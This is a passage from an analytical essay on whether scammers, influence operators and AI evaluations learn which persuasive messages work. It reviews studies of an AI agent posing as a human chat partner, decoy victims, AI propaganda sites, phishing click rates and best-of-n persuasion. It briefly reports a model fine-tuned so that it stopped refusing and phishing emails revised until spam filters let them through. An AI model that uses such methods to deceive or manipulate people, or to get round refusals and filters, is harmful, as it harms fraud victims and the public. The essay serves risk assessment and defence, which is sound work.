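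Automation would make randomized tests easier. Software can give each new contact a script at random and log everything that follows, which removes the differences between workers that spoil informal comparisons. Gressel and colleagues heard of bots that send greetings, but had no reports of a scam that automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That may change soon, if it hasn't already. The model behind Chatterbox's fake victims cost about $2 a day at its busiest, though the system also needed phones and human reviewers.

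Some attackers already use automatic feedback loops when software can check the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested whether security products detected its malware, and kept rebuilding any that was detected. Attackers can run that test whenever they want, but it takes weeks to find out whether romance baiting has worked on a victim.

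### A trial of an AI scammer

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the trust-building work. Participants, recruited from a university community and its networks, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. Both partners followed agendas based on scam playbooks, without romance, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

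Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the person asked. They also rated the AI more trustworthy overall (p = 0.007), and many said it listened well. Most sent far more messages to the AI than to the person.

About ten people complied with the AI's request and about four with the human partner's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but a standard paired test on those counts gives a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both requests. The AI recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, so the choice of app could explain part of the difference. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did this work as part of their regular jobs. Experienced scammers might have done better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers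 say were unrelated to the study.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, and participants in a study have some reason to trust the people they meet in it. The results suggest that a 2025 language model could keep up a friendly conversation for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person, but they don't show how many people would have sent money.

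The researchers also used one agent design and didn't select the most persuasive messages from many versions. The 46% is therefore closer to a starting point for a best-of-n persuasion curve than to evidence of how steeply the curve rises.

### What takedowns do to a test

Closing a scammer's accounts stops some frauds directly and also cuts off responses that haven't arrived yet, especially slow ones. Suppose accounts last 14 days on average, with the same chance of removal each day, and the scammer loses every open conversation when an account is closed. The scammer would still see about 93% of the replies that take one day, but only about 12% of the payments that take 30 days.

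For the network with 300 payments a month, that would leave about 35 payments to learn from, and the gain from choosing the best script would fall from 42% to roughly 23%. Replies would be almost unaffected, so takedowns push scammers towards judging scripts by early proxies. (The scammer in this example would also have lost 88% of the income, which is the more important effect.)

Scammers try to move conversations somewhere safer. In the longer Chatterbox conversations, 63.4% of scammers asked to switch to another app. A worker told Gressel and colleagues that staff persuaded people to delete their dating apps, supposedly as a sign of commitment, because they knew their own accounts there would soon change. When this works, removing a scammer's account from the dating app prevents new contacts but doesn't interrupt existing ones. OpenAI reports that after WhatsApp banned one scam centre's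 investment groups, the operators told people that a competitor had falsely reported them, probably to explain away the bans.

Takedowns can also distort the comparison between scripts. If one script's account lasts three days and another's lasts twenty, the second will probably collect more payments regardless of which script is better. But the early ban may be informative if something in the first script led people to report it. A scammer wants a script that brings in money and escapes notice, and a ban is a fast, free signal that the script was noticed.

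OpenAI finds that after a disruption, large scam centres usually restart with some changes to their behaviour. They lose accounts and ongoing conversations but keep their staff and playbooks. If they change the script, the platform and the cover story at once, they will struggle to tell which change helped.

### Decoy victims

Decoy victims add false responses instead of removing real ones. Siadati and colleagues studied a system that started 2,638 email exchanges with scammers over about five months. It was designed to get them to reveal the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets they used, so that banks could act on them. Scammers replied in 1,285 exchanges and gave payment details in 466, or 17.7% of the total. The paper's headline rate of about 32% excludes scammers who never replied. However, 466 out of 1,285 is 36%, and the paper gives other counts of successes elsewhere, so the exact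 rate is uncertain. Half of the successful exchanges produced payment details within 3.3 days.

Chatterbox instead waits for scammers to make contact. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, its 37 fake people on Truth Social and Bluesky heard from 4,725 scam accounts and talked to 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Scammers sent about two messages for every one they received. Payment details typically came up only after about 70 messages, so a scammer could do a lot of work before learning anything from a fake victim's failure to pay.

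Decoys that reply to every message only slightly reduce the gain from a test. In the charity example, the best gain at a 1% response rate was 54%. If a fraudster runs the same test and one recipient in 100 is a decoy, half of all replies are fake, but the gain only falls to about 47%. The decoys add roughly the same number of replies to every version, so the better versions still tend to get more replies.

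Decoys can distort reply counts more if they reply to some messages more often than others, as link-opening crawlers can distort click counts. In the invented example below, the decoys reply more often to the message that is more obviously a scam.

| Opening message | Real replies | Decoy replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Subtle | 130 | 20 | 150 |

A scammer who chose messages by counting replies would pick the obvious message and get 23% fewer replies from real people. Chatterbox might already have a slight effect of this kind, because human reviewers, for ethical reasons, end any conversation that doesn't clearly look like a scam. The most recognisable scammers therefore get the longest conversations.

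Decoys never pay, so their replies don't mislead a scammer who waits for payments. Decoys mainly degrade the early signals, and takedowns mainly remove the late ones, so the two defences could work well together. Payment counts become less reliable only if banks block the accounts that scammers reveal to decoys. Anyone who looked only at the money received would then mistake a real victim's failed transfer for a failure of the script.

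Scammers also try to detect decoys. Most Chatterbox conversations included questions that tested whether the target was real, and scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1% of them. Some used "alaye", a codeword Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. Chatterbox's model replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim probably would.

Other defences still give scammers an accurate signal. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Someone who checks a message this way and stops replying is protected, but the scammer can correctly infer from their silence that the message failed. If enough people did this, scammers who select messages by response would end up favouring those that ChatGPT doesn't recognise as scams.

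### Do decoys change what scammers learn?

Neither deployment measured whether fraudsters select their messages by victims' responses. Siadati and colleagues measured how often and how quickly scammers gave up payment details. *Victim as a Service* leaves scammers' adaptation and results to later work. Both systems were also tiny compared with the number of real people scammers contact, so any effect on what scammers learned was probably too small to notice.

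An experiment with decoys could help to show whether scammers select messages by response. The decoys could reply warmly to some kinds of opening message and ignore others, with the favoured kind chosen at random for each scam group. If a group's later messages moved towards the kind its decoys had favoured, the group must be learning from replies. If nothing changed, the group may be following a fixed playbook, or the decoys may be too few to influence it. The researchers would need to link scam accounts to groups. They would also need to favour only openings that real people can easily recognise as scams, so that the experiment didn't teach scammers to write better ones.

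## What can influence operators learn from their audiences?

An influence operator, meaning anyone who tries to shift public opinion for a party, a company or a government, has no measure of success as clear as the payments a fraudster can count. Views, likes and shares appear within minutes, but nobody can see whether beliefs have changed. Votes are secret, arrive late and depend on much besides the operator's messages.

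Operators can get feedback by paying people to view messages and answer questions, by reading the figures platforms give advertisers, or by watching how people react to ordinary posts. Lawful campaigns can do all three. Covert operators rely mostly on reactions to posts, which cost almost nothing to collect but reveal the least about persuasion.

### Paying people to answer questions

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 survey experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people in 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance, then asked them to rate the candidates and say how they would vote.

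The average ad moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in vote intentions could have been chance. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The ads' estimated effects varied no more than sampling error would explain (p = 0.09 for ratings and 0.07 for votes).

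This doesn't prove the ads were equally good. Coppock and colleagues estimated the spread for vote choice at 2 points, almost three times the average effect, but couldn't rule out zero. Suppose a campaign tests 50 ads on 250 people each, about the group size in many of these experiments. By the earlier formula, if the spread is 2 points, the top scorer will on average be 2.4 points better than a typical ad. If the spread is 0.3 points, as Hewitt and colleagues estimated for the 2020 presidential race, it will be only 0.06 points better. (Adjusting for viewers' party and past views would improve both figures.) The test could therefore be very useful or almost worthless, and 34,000 respondents were too few to settle which. The 2020 estimate is more precise, so the smaller gain is more likely for presidential ads.

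The experiments also illustrate the winner's curse. According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the largest positive effect on ratings was 0.43 points, for an ad tested about a week before the election. That is nearly nine times the average. A campaign that had run only that test might have thought it had found an extraordinary ad.

### Measuring votes

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of real elections with nine of their own, which they ran with a group that sends canvassers door to door. In most of these studies, a campaign randomly chose which voters would get its mail, calls, ads or visits. Researchers then surveyed the voters or, because individual ballots are secret, compared official results between precincts that the campaign had and hadn't contacted.

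One estimate is that contact in the last two months of a general election wins one extra vote per 800 people, with a margin of error that includes zero. Single studies were often far too noisy to guide anyone. One canvassing experiment produced an estimate of −30 percentage points, with an interval from −60 to just above zero.

Suppose the spread in effects across messages is about half the average effect, as in the campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied. In a general election, the spread would then be about 0.06 points, and a reliability of one half would require the votes of roughly 600,000 people per message. In ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to follow, the average effect was 3.2 points, so under the same assumption only about 900 voters per message would be needed.

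Early results can also mislead. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election, the effect averaged 2.1 points in studies that measured it immediately. In studies that measured it later, the average was −0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that chose messages by their immediate effects might be comparing effects that would all disappear before election day.

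Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* describes a counterexample, a canvassing group that used early field experiments to find voters who were unusually easy to persuade. This gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race. Follow-up studies found that the same groups stayed persuadable until election day, so the early results weren't just luck. But like fraudsters who drop unpromising victims, the canvassers were learning whom to talk to rather than which message to use. They also needed large experiments, and found unusually persuadable voters in only some elections.

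### Counting clicks and likes

An advertising dashboard shows how many people saw each ad and how many clicked. Those counts can be very precise even when the effect on votes is unknown. Kalla and Broockman's analysis includes two experiments with online ads, which produced estimates of 0 and 1.1 percentage points, with margins of error of about 4 and 6 points that more clicks would not have narrowed.

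Dashboard comparisons of ads can also be unfair. Unless the advertiser sets up a randomized test, the platform decides who sees each ad, so one ad may get more clicks because it reached people who were already more interested. Buying ads also leaves a payment trail, which is a risk for a covert operator.

Ordinary posts have all these problems, and the operator has less control over who sees them. Existing supporters are a large part of many political audiences, and they like posts they already agree with. Suppose a page has 9,000 supporters and 1,000 undecided readers. A rousing post gets likes from 5% of the supporters and 0.5% of the undecided, or 455 in total. A calmer post gets likes from 1% of the supporters and 4% of the undecided, or 130. An operator who counts likes will keep the rousing post, although the calmer one got likes from eight times as many undecided readers.

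When OpenAI reviewed the cases in its February 2026 report, it concluded that engagement probably depended more on the popularity of the posting account than on AI-generated content. An operator who copies the most successful post may therefore be copying one that did well because of the account, much like a scam manager who copies a script that worked because of a talented worker.

Some of the engagement is fake, and some of that comes from the operators themselves. The Decoder describes an earlier OpenAI report on covert campaigns that used AI to write replies to their own posts. An operator can subtract its own accounts' engagement from the count, but not that of other people's bots. Fake likes can still be useful if they lead a platform to show a post to more people, but they don't help the operator find out which post is persuasive.

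### What one propaganda site did with AI

The clearest before-and-after study of AI in a covert operation concerns DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a chosen slant. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from before and after the change.

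After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before, and covered a wider range of topics. To compare persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the switch and ten written after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older set did so slightly more, but the difference could have been chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

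AI therefore increased output without measurably changing how persuasive the articles were. We would expect this from a tool that writes more articles without learning which ones work, but a sample of ten articles from each period could easily miss a modest improvement.

Stray text in some articles shows that the site did have a kind of verifier, a model that scored source stories, probably to help choose which to rewrite. In two leaked examples, the model gave a story 75 and described it as important or as covering a significant event. These scores were based on the model's assessment of the news, not on readers' responses, and Wack and colleagues report no system that fed responses back into the writing.

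The operators could still have learned from their biggest successes. Most of the articles were probably there to make the site look real, while its main purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The operators could have noticed a response that large without a statistical test. After journalists exposed DC Weekly, several similar sites appeared, which Wack and colleagues take as a sign that the operators considered DC Weekly a success.

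If a few stories spread far more than the rest, as in the fat-tailed case described earlier, operators can identify them from engagement even when it is too noisy to rank ordinary posts. But a story can spread widely among people who already believed something similar, so even very wide reach is weak evidence that it changed minds.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson released an archive of its internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes them as saying that GoLaxy's content "adapts in real-time". If that means GoLaxy's system learns from audiences, it would be the most direct known example of people's responses serving as a verifier for covert political messages.

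Public evidence of what influence operators learn from their audiences is limited. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the documents by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. In what appear to be pitch materials, the company GoLaxy describes a system that monitors political discussion, identifies targets, writes text in several styles and distributes it through hundreds of fake accounts. Monitoring can show that a topic is becoming popular, but not whether GoLaxy's own posts caused it. The summary doesn't mention any comparison of different messages on similar audiences. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company.

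Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy's known fake accounts are at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. The company had trouble creating convincing accounts on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it abandoned bulk automation and gave each persona one device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone.

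Operators who learned to avoid bans got their feedback from platforms rather than readers. Avoiding bans also makes persuasion harder to test, because each extra account takes more work and fewer accounts reach fewer people.

### Could AI swarms test messages continuously?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect influence operations to become much better at learning. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions in real time and need little human oversight. They write that, with enough signals, such swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning versions and improve them faster than people could.

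This is a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. DC Weekly doesn't meet their definition of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) likewise notes that a large volume of AI-written political content isn't necessarily a swarm. It reserves the upper levels of its scale for agents that change their messages in response to engagement or revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

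The forecast depends on having enough signals. In the charity example, each version needed about 1,100 recipients to reach a reliability of one half. A million two-version tests with that reliability would need 2.2 billion views by real people. Schroeder and colleagues also imagine thousands of experiments per hour, and even one thousand would need 2.2 million views an hour. Upworthy's headline tests took more than two years to collect 277 million views.

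But a swarm could learn from small, individually inconclusive tests by pooling them across thousands of accounts, much as Meta's ad-writing model improved by learning from millions of noisy comparisons. It could also read replies, which contain more information than likes, although the few people who reply may not resemble the majority who don't. Combining evidence this way seems a more plausible route to the forecast coming true than running millions of separate tests.

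Such a system would still learn mainly what people react to. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents might infer voting intentions and the success of tactics from engagement, but this would only work if engagement were a good proxy for votes. If the swarm's agents also liked and answered one another's posts, the swarm would first have to remove its own activity from the data.

### Why engagement is low

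So far, many known operations have had little engagement to learn from. OpenAI found that most posts in Operation Nine-emdash Line drew little or no visible reaction, and placed it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads. None of the campaigns in the earlier report described by The Decoder rose above the second level. Lawfare describes a covert network that promoted US interests abroad with almost no audience engagement. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that an AI-written site got almost no traffic despite backing from large companies and political funding groups.

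Audience feedback may be useless to influence operators with small audiences. At a 1% response rate, a post that 50 people see has a 61% chance of getting no response. At double that rate, the chance is still 36%. An operator could therefore hardly notice even a large improvement, and a better language model wouldn't change that.

The other interpretation is that operators have not yet used feedback well. Audiences don't have to be small, because an operator can buy ads or recruit popular accounts. Lawful advertisers' experience shows that click data can help increase clicks when there is enough of it. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar argument about Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posted on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the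 limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to try new approaches, and note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust.

Threat reports can't settle the matter, because they cover only operations that someone caught. An operation that persuaded a popular commentator to repeat its claims might look like ordinary politics. Still, an operator whose posts get no reaction for months has clear feedback that the method is failing. Anyone trying to maximise engagement should then change the method or stop. Operators who carry on may be unable to do better, or their employers may be rewarding something other than engagement.

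### Paid by the post

Ohlberg describes a large commercial market in China for monitoring and steering online opinion. Its customers include local governments, police, universities and hospitals. Officials' careers can suffer if public criticism gets out of control. Many companies sell software for managing people who post comments. One system's three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Another lets managers assign tasks, distribute talking points and track activity. Customers can use this kind of software to confirm that comments were posted, whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

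In one operation covered by OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports and to help automate their posting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations. These cases suggest that some operators put effort into looking productive to their superiors, though neither case shows how anyone was paid.

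A contractor paid per post has little reason to measure persuasion, because measurement costs money and, since campaign effects are usually small, an honest result might well show no detectable effect. A contractor paid per like can buy likes, and Schroeder and colleagues note that these are sold very cheaply. Choosing messages by these measures resembles using Hou's grader that checked only the format of an answer. A language model can make the problem worse, because an operator who more than doubles output, as DC Weekly did, will look more successful to a customer who counts articles.

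Some customers want censorship rather than persuasion. Ohlberg notes that even simple bot networks can act as censors by flooding discussions or reporting posts in bulk. The operator can then see directly whether a discussion has been drowned out or a post has disappeared, which is a faster and clearer signal than any measure of opinion.

A customer who does want persuasion could pay for surveys to measure it. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, surveying as many people as Coppock and colleagues did would cost about $85,000, which a government could easily afford. The government could commission the surveys through a front company and pay its contractors according to the results. Surveys would be a far better verifier than likes, though they would measure immediate opinions rather than votes.

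## What do evaluations of single messages miss?

To measure how persuasive a language model is, researchers run much the same surveys that a government could buy. Most of these surveys measure the single-message effect. Researchers have the model write messages, show each person one, ask for their opinion straight afterwards and compare the answers with a control group's. The model's score is the average effect of its messages. Studies of phishing, in which a fraudster imitates someone trustworthy to get people to open a link or give up information, usually count clicks instead of measuring opinions.

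A score from a single-message evaluation describes a typical message, seen once by someone who agreed to take part. A real persuader may send better messages to easier targets, or may have every message blocked by a spam filter.

### Bigger models, one message

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 24 models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Each of the 25,982 American adults in the experiment read one AI message, one human message or nothing, then answered four questions about the issue. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points.

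Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank as size increased. The best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times the size of the largest one tested would gain less than one point. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models when the experiment ran in spring 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. The most likely reason is that much of the advantage of size came from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side, which the strongest models already did every time. Nobody had trained these models to persuade, and they had no information about their readers.

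No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages either. But this comparison favoured the humans, because the ten human messages came from earlier research that had found them persuasive, while the models' messages were untested.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This measures the models only against humans, so they could still have been persuasive. About three quarters of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, and the average hides those differences.

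Those differences are hard to identify. The choice between a single message and a conversation made no detectable difference by itself. When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the subject, the estimate was about half a standard deviation higher for conversations, but they warn that this analysis may fit noise because it used five predictors to explain 12 estimates. Only one of the 12 measured behaviour, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

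A persuasion score can depend heavily on the experiment's set-up. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. GPT-4's texts were personalised but moved people no more than neutral text did. GPT-4 Turbo had been among the most persuasive models in the 2024 experiment, which used different issues and showed each person one message.

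### Clicks on test emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, who were recruited around universities and expected targeted marketing, into four groups and sent each group a different type of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary spam-like email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

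Each group had about 25 people, so the three higher figures each have a margin of error of almost 20 points, and AI could have been much better or much worse than the experts. The AI also wrote a different email for each person, while the experts sent their whole group the same one, an offer of research collaboration, so their result depends heavily on how good that email was.

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters and Heiding tested nine AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The reporters had generated several dozen emails and chosen the nine that seemed likeliest to work, so the 11% is the click rate for emails already selected once, with the reporters' judgement as the verifier. Four of the nine got no clicks, but that could easily be chance if each went to about 12 people, so the test is weak evidence of whether the reporters chose well.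 Separately, readers asked to pick the more popular Upworthy headline did no better than guessing.

Researchers at Brigham Young University found that AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. KSL doesn't report how many people took part or whether they actually clicked or only said they would.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measured stated intentions. In it, 180 working adults judged emails with four levels of detail about their jobs, knowing that the emails were simulated phishing. The odds of their saying they would open the link rose by 28% with each level (a separate figure from KSL's 28%) and roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

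These click rates can't be ranked, because the studies used different audiences and told them different things. For comparison, Reuters reports that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent their own staff millions of test emails in one year, and 5.8% of them succeeded.

### Two models with the same average

*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons why AI might persuade better than people, the first being that it can write many candidate responses and use the most persuasive. An average over messages doesn't measure the advantage of choosing the best one. The political study also estimated that the standard deviation of true effects was 3.42 points between messages by the same model on the same issue, compared with 0.98 points between models after accounting for model size.

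Which message a person read mattered much more than which model of a given size wrote it. With a perfect verifier, choosing the better of two messages would add about 1.9 points, more than the study's predicted gain from a model ten times larger. Choosing the best of ten would add 5.3 points, nearly doubling the average effect.

A campaign would gain less from a real test. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the campaign shows each of ten messages to 50 people. By the earlier formula, the winning message would be about 3.7 points better than average. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, the test would cost $1,250.

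The spread of 3.42 is probably too high for a strong model, because it pools all 24 models and the smallest often failed to write a coherent argument. If the true spread is half as large, the same test would produce a gain of only 1.1 points, still about the gain the study predicts for far larger models.

The table compares three imaginary models under the same assumptions, with 50 readers for every message tested. The last two columns show the true effect of the winning message, in points.

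| Model | Single-message effect | Spread | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

A single-message evaluation would rate A and B as equally persuasive and C as less persuasive. After selection, C is well ahead of A. If a developer released C instead of A because C scored lower, people who send one untested message would get a slightly less persuasive model, but people who test their messages would get a more persuasive one.

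The spread also makes the averages less reliable. Each model in the political study wrote 30 messages. With a spread of 3.42, the difference between two models' scores would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points even if the researchers had surveyed everyone in the country.

### What else can make the risk larger

Evaluations of single messages miss a model's ability to respond to objections. In the UK experiments with a reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues found that both conversation and selection among replies could make a model more persuasive. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor targeted messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. On balance, a single-message score probably understates how persuasive a model can be with a willing listener.

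Studies also average results over everyone they recruit, while a persuader can choose whom to target. If only one person in ten is open to an appeal and 10% of them respond, a test on the general public will show a response rate of 1%. A sender who can find those people will get a 10% response rate with the same text.

There is weaker evidence that tailoring the text to each person helps. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored political messages and its untailored ones. In phishing, Francia and colleagues found that job details helped when they fitted a person's routine but raised suspicion when they were wrong or vague.

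The study also found that as the emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. A click rate doesn't measure this change. A deleted email harms a fraudster much less than a reported one, because a report can lead to a ban.

Evaluations of single messages also leave out cost. Heiding and colleagues found that the AI emails and the expert email got the same click rate, yet they estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. That gain comes from writing to more people at a lower cost. A model could therefore increase the number of victims without becoming more persuasive.

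### What can make it smaller

Survey participants are paid to read the message. If only one in ten recipients reads a political email, an effect of 5.77 points among readers becomes 0.58 points across the mailing list. Filters also stop some messages before anyone sees them. Email programs blocked the first versions of the spam-like email that Heiding and colleagues planned to use, so the researchers revised it until every program they tried accepted it. Other senders can also use filters this way to find messages that get through.

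Most tests also leave out opposing messages. Voters hear from rival campaigns, and if both use equally persuasive models, much of the effect may cancel out. Opinions also drift back in the months after a message, which a measurement taken right after it can't detect.

Applying a separate discount for each of these would count some losses twice, because the hundredfold gap between survey and field effects of campaign ads already includes inattention, competition and some decay. If the same gap applied to written messages, an effect of 5.77 points would shrink to about 0.06. Perfectly choosing the best of ten messages would nearly double that to 0.11, which is still very small.

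The factors that lower the risk from political persuasion do less to lower the risk from fraud. A payment is already a real outcome, so there is no survey effect that could shrink in the field, and it doesn't matter to the fraudster if the victim has second thoughts a month later. Inattention and filters still reduce the number of victims, but a fraudster who can write to millions of people needs very few of them to respond.

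### A contest with experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, addresses several of these gaps. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments were about UK policies, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

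| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

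The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The result therefore implies less about scams by short text, though the AI in the romance-baiting trial did well with friendly chat.

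The tournament is a rare example of selection on human responses, although it selected people instead of messages. In four rounds, 1,154 members of the public held 9,475 conversations. The researchers then invited roughly the most persuasive tenth to the main experiment, where their persuasive effect on new people was 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public. Better pay, practice and advance notice may explain part of the difference. The AI's messages did not go through a similar selection.

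### Real donations and fading opinions

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The paper calls the AI more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence.

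Human responses had helped to select both the model and the instructions used in this experiment. The researchers chose the model that had done best in their earlier experiments and a strategy that had worked in a previous study of political action. Because the donations came from a new test, luck in the earlier studies couldn't inflate the result. But the researchers didn't generate several replies and choose among them by people's responses, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasion changes with n in best-of-n selection.

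In September 2026, the researchers surveyed participants again. Among respondents from the policy experiments, who had typically taken part ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

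The study therefore covers conversation, real behaviour and decay. It doesn't show what happens when people haven't agreed to talk, when more than £1 is at stake, or when an opponent answers back. According to the paper, conversations this long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each contact is.

### What AI developers test

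OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each company will test for. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI dropped that category in the April 2025 version and left the problem mainly to usage rules and enforcement. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to make weapons and automating AI research, but not for persuasion. The companies revise these documents often, so their current positions may differ.

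None of the three appears to have published a study that selects messages by human responses and then tests those messages on new people. Anthropic published a single-message test in 2024, in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument by Claude or a human.

Others can use the results of such a test to select training data. Dalmiere and colleagues first trained a small open model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing, then trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's test. The second step made the model's texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the conspiracy training alone had. They then used the before-and-after ratings to pair stronger arguments with weaker ones and trained the model to prefer the stronger. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, but with about 167 people per condition, the experiment could have missed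 a gain of 0.2.

The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the contest with experts, doesn't allow its researchers to share most of the transcripts. One reason they give is that someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled with their persuasive effects.

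## How could an evaluation report persuasion under selection?

A laboratory could use the kind of survey it already runs for single messages to estimate how much selection adds to a model's persuasiveness. It would need more messages, more participants and a second round of testing, but not a real campaign. Once it knows the messages' average effect and how much the effects vary, it can calculate how well the selected message would do for senders with different response budgets.

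### The design

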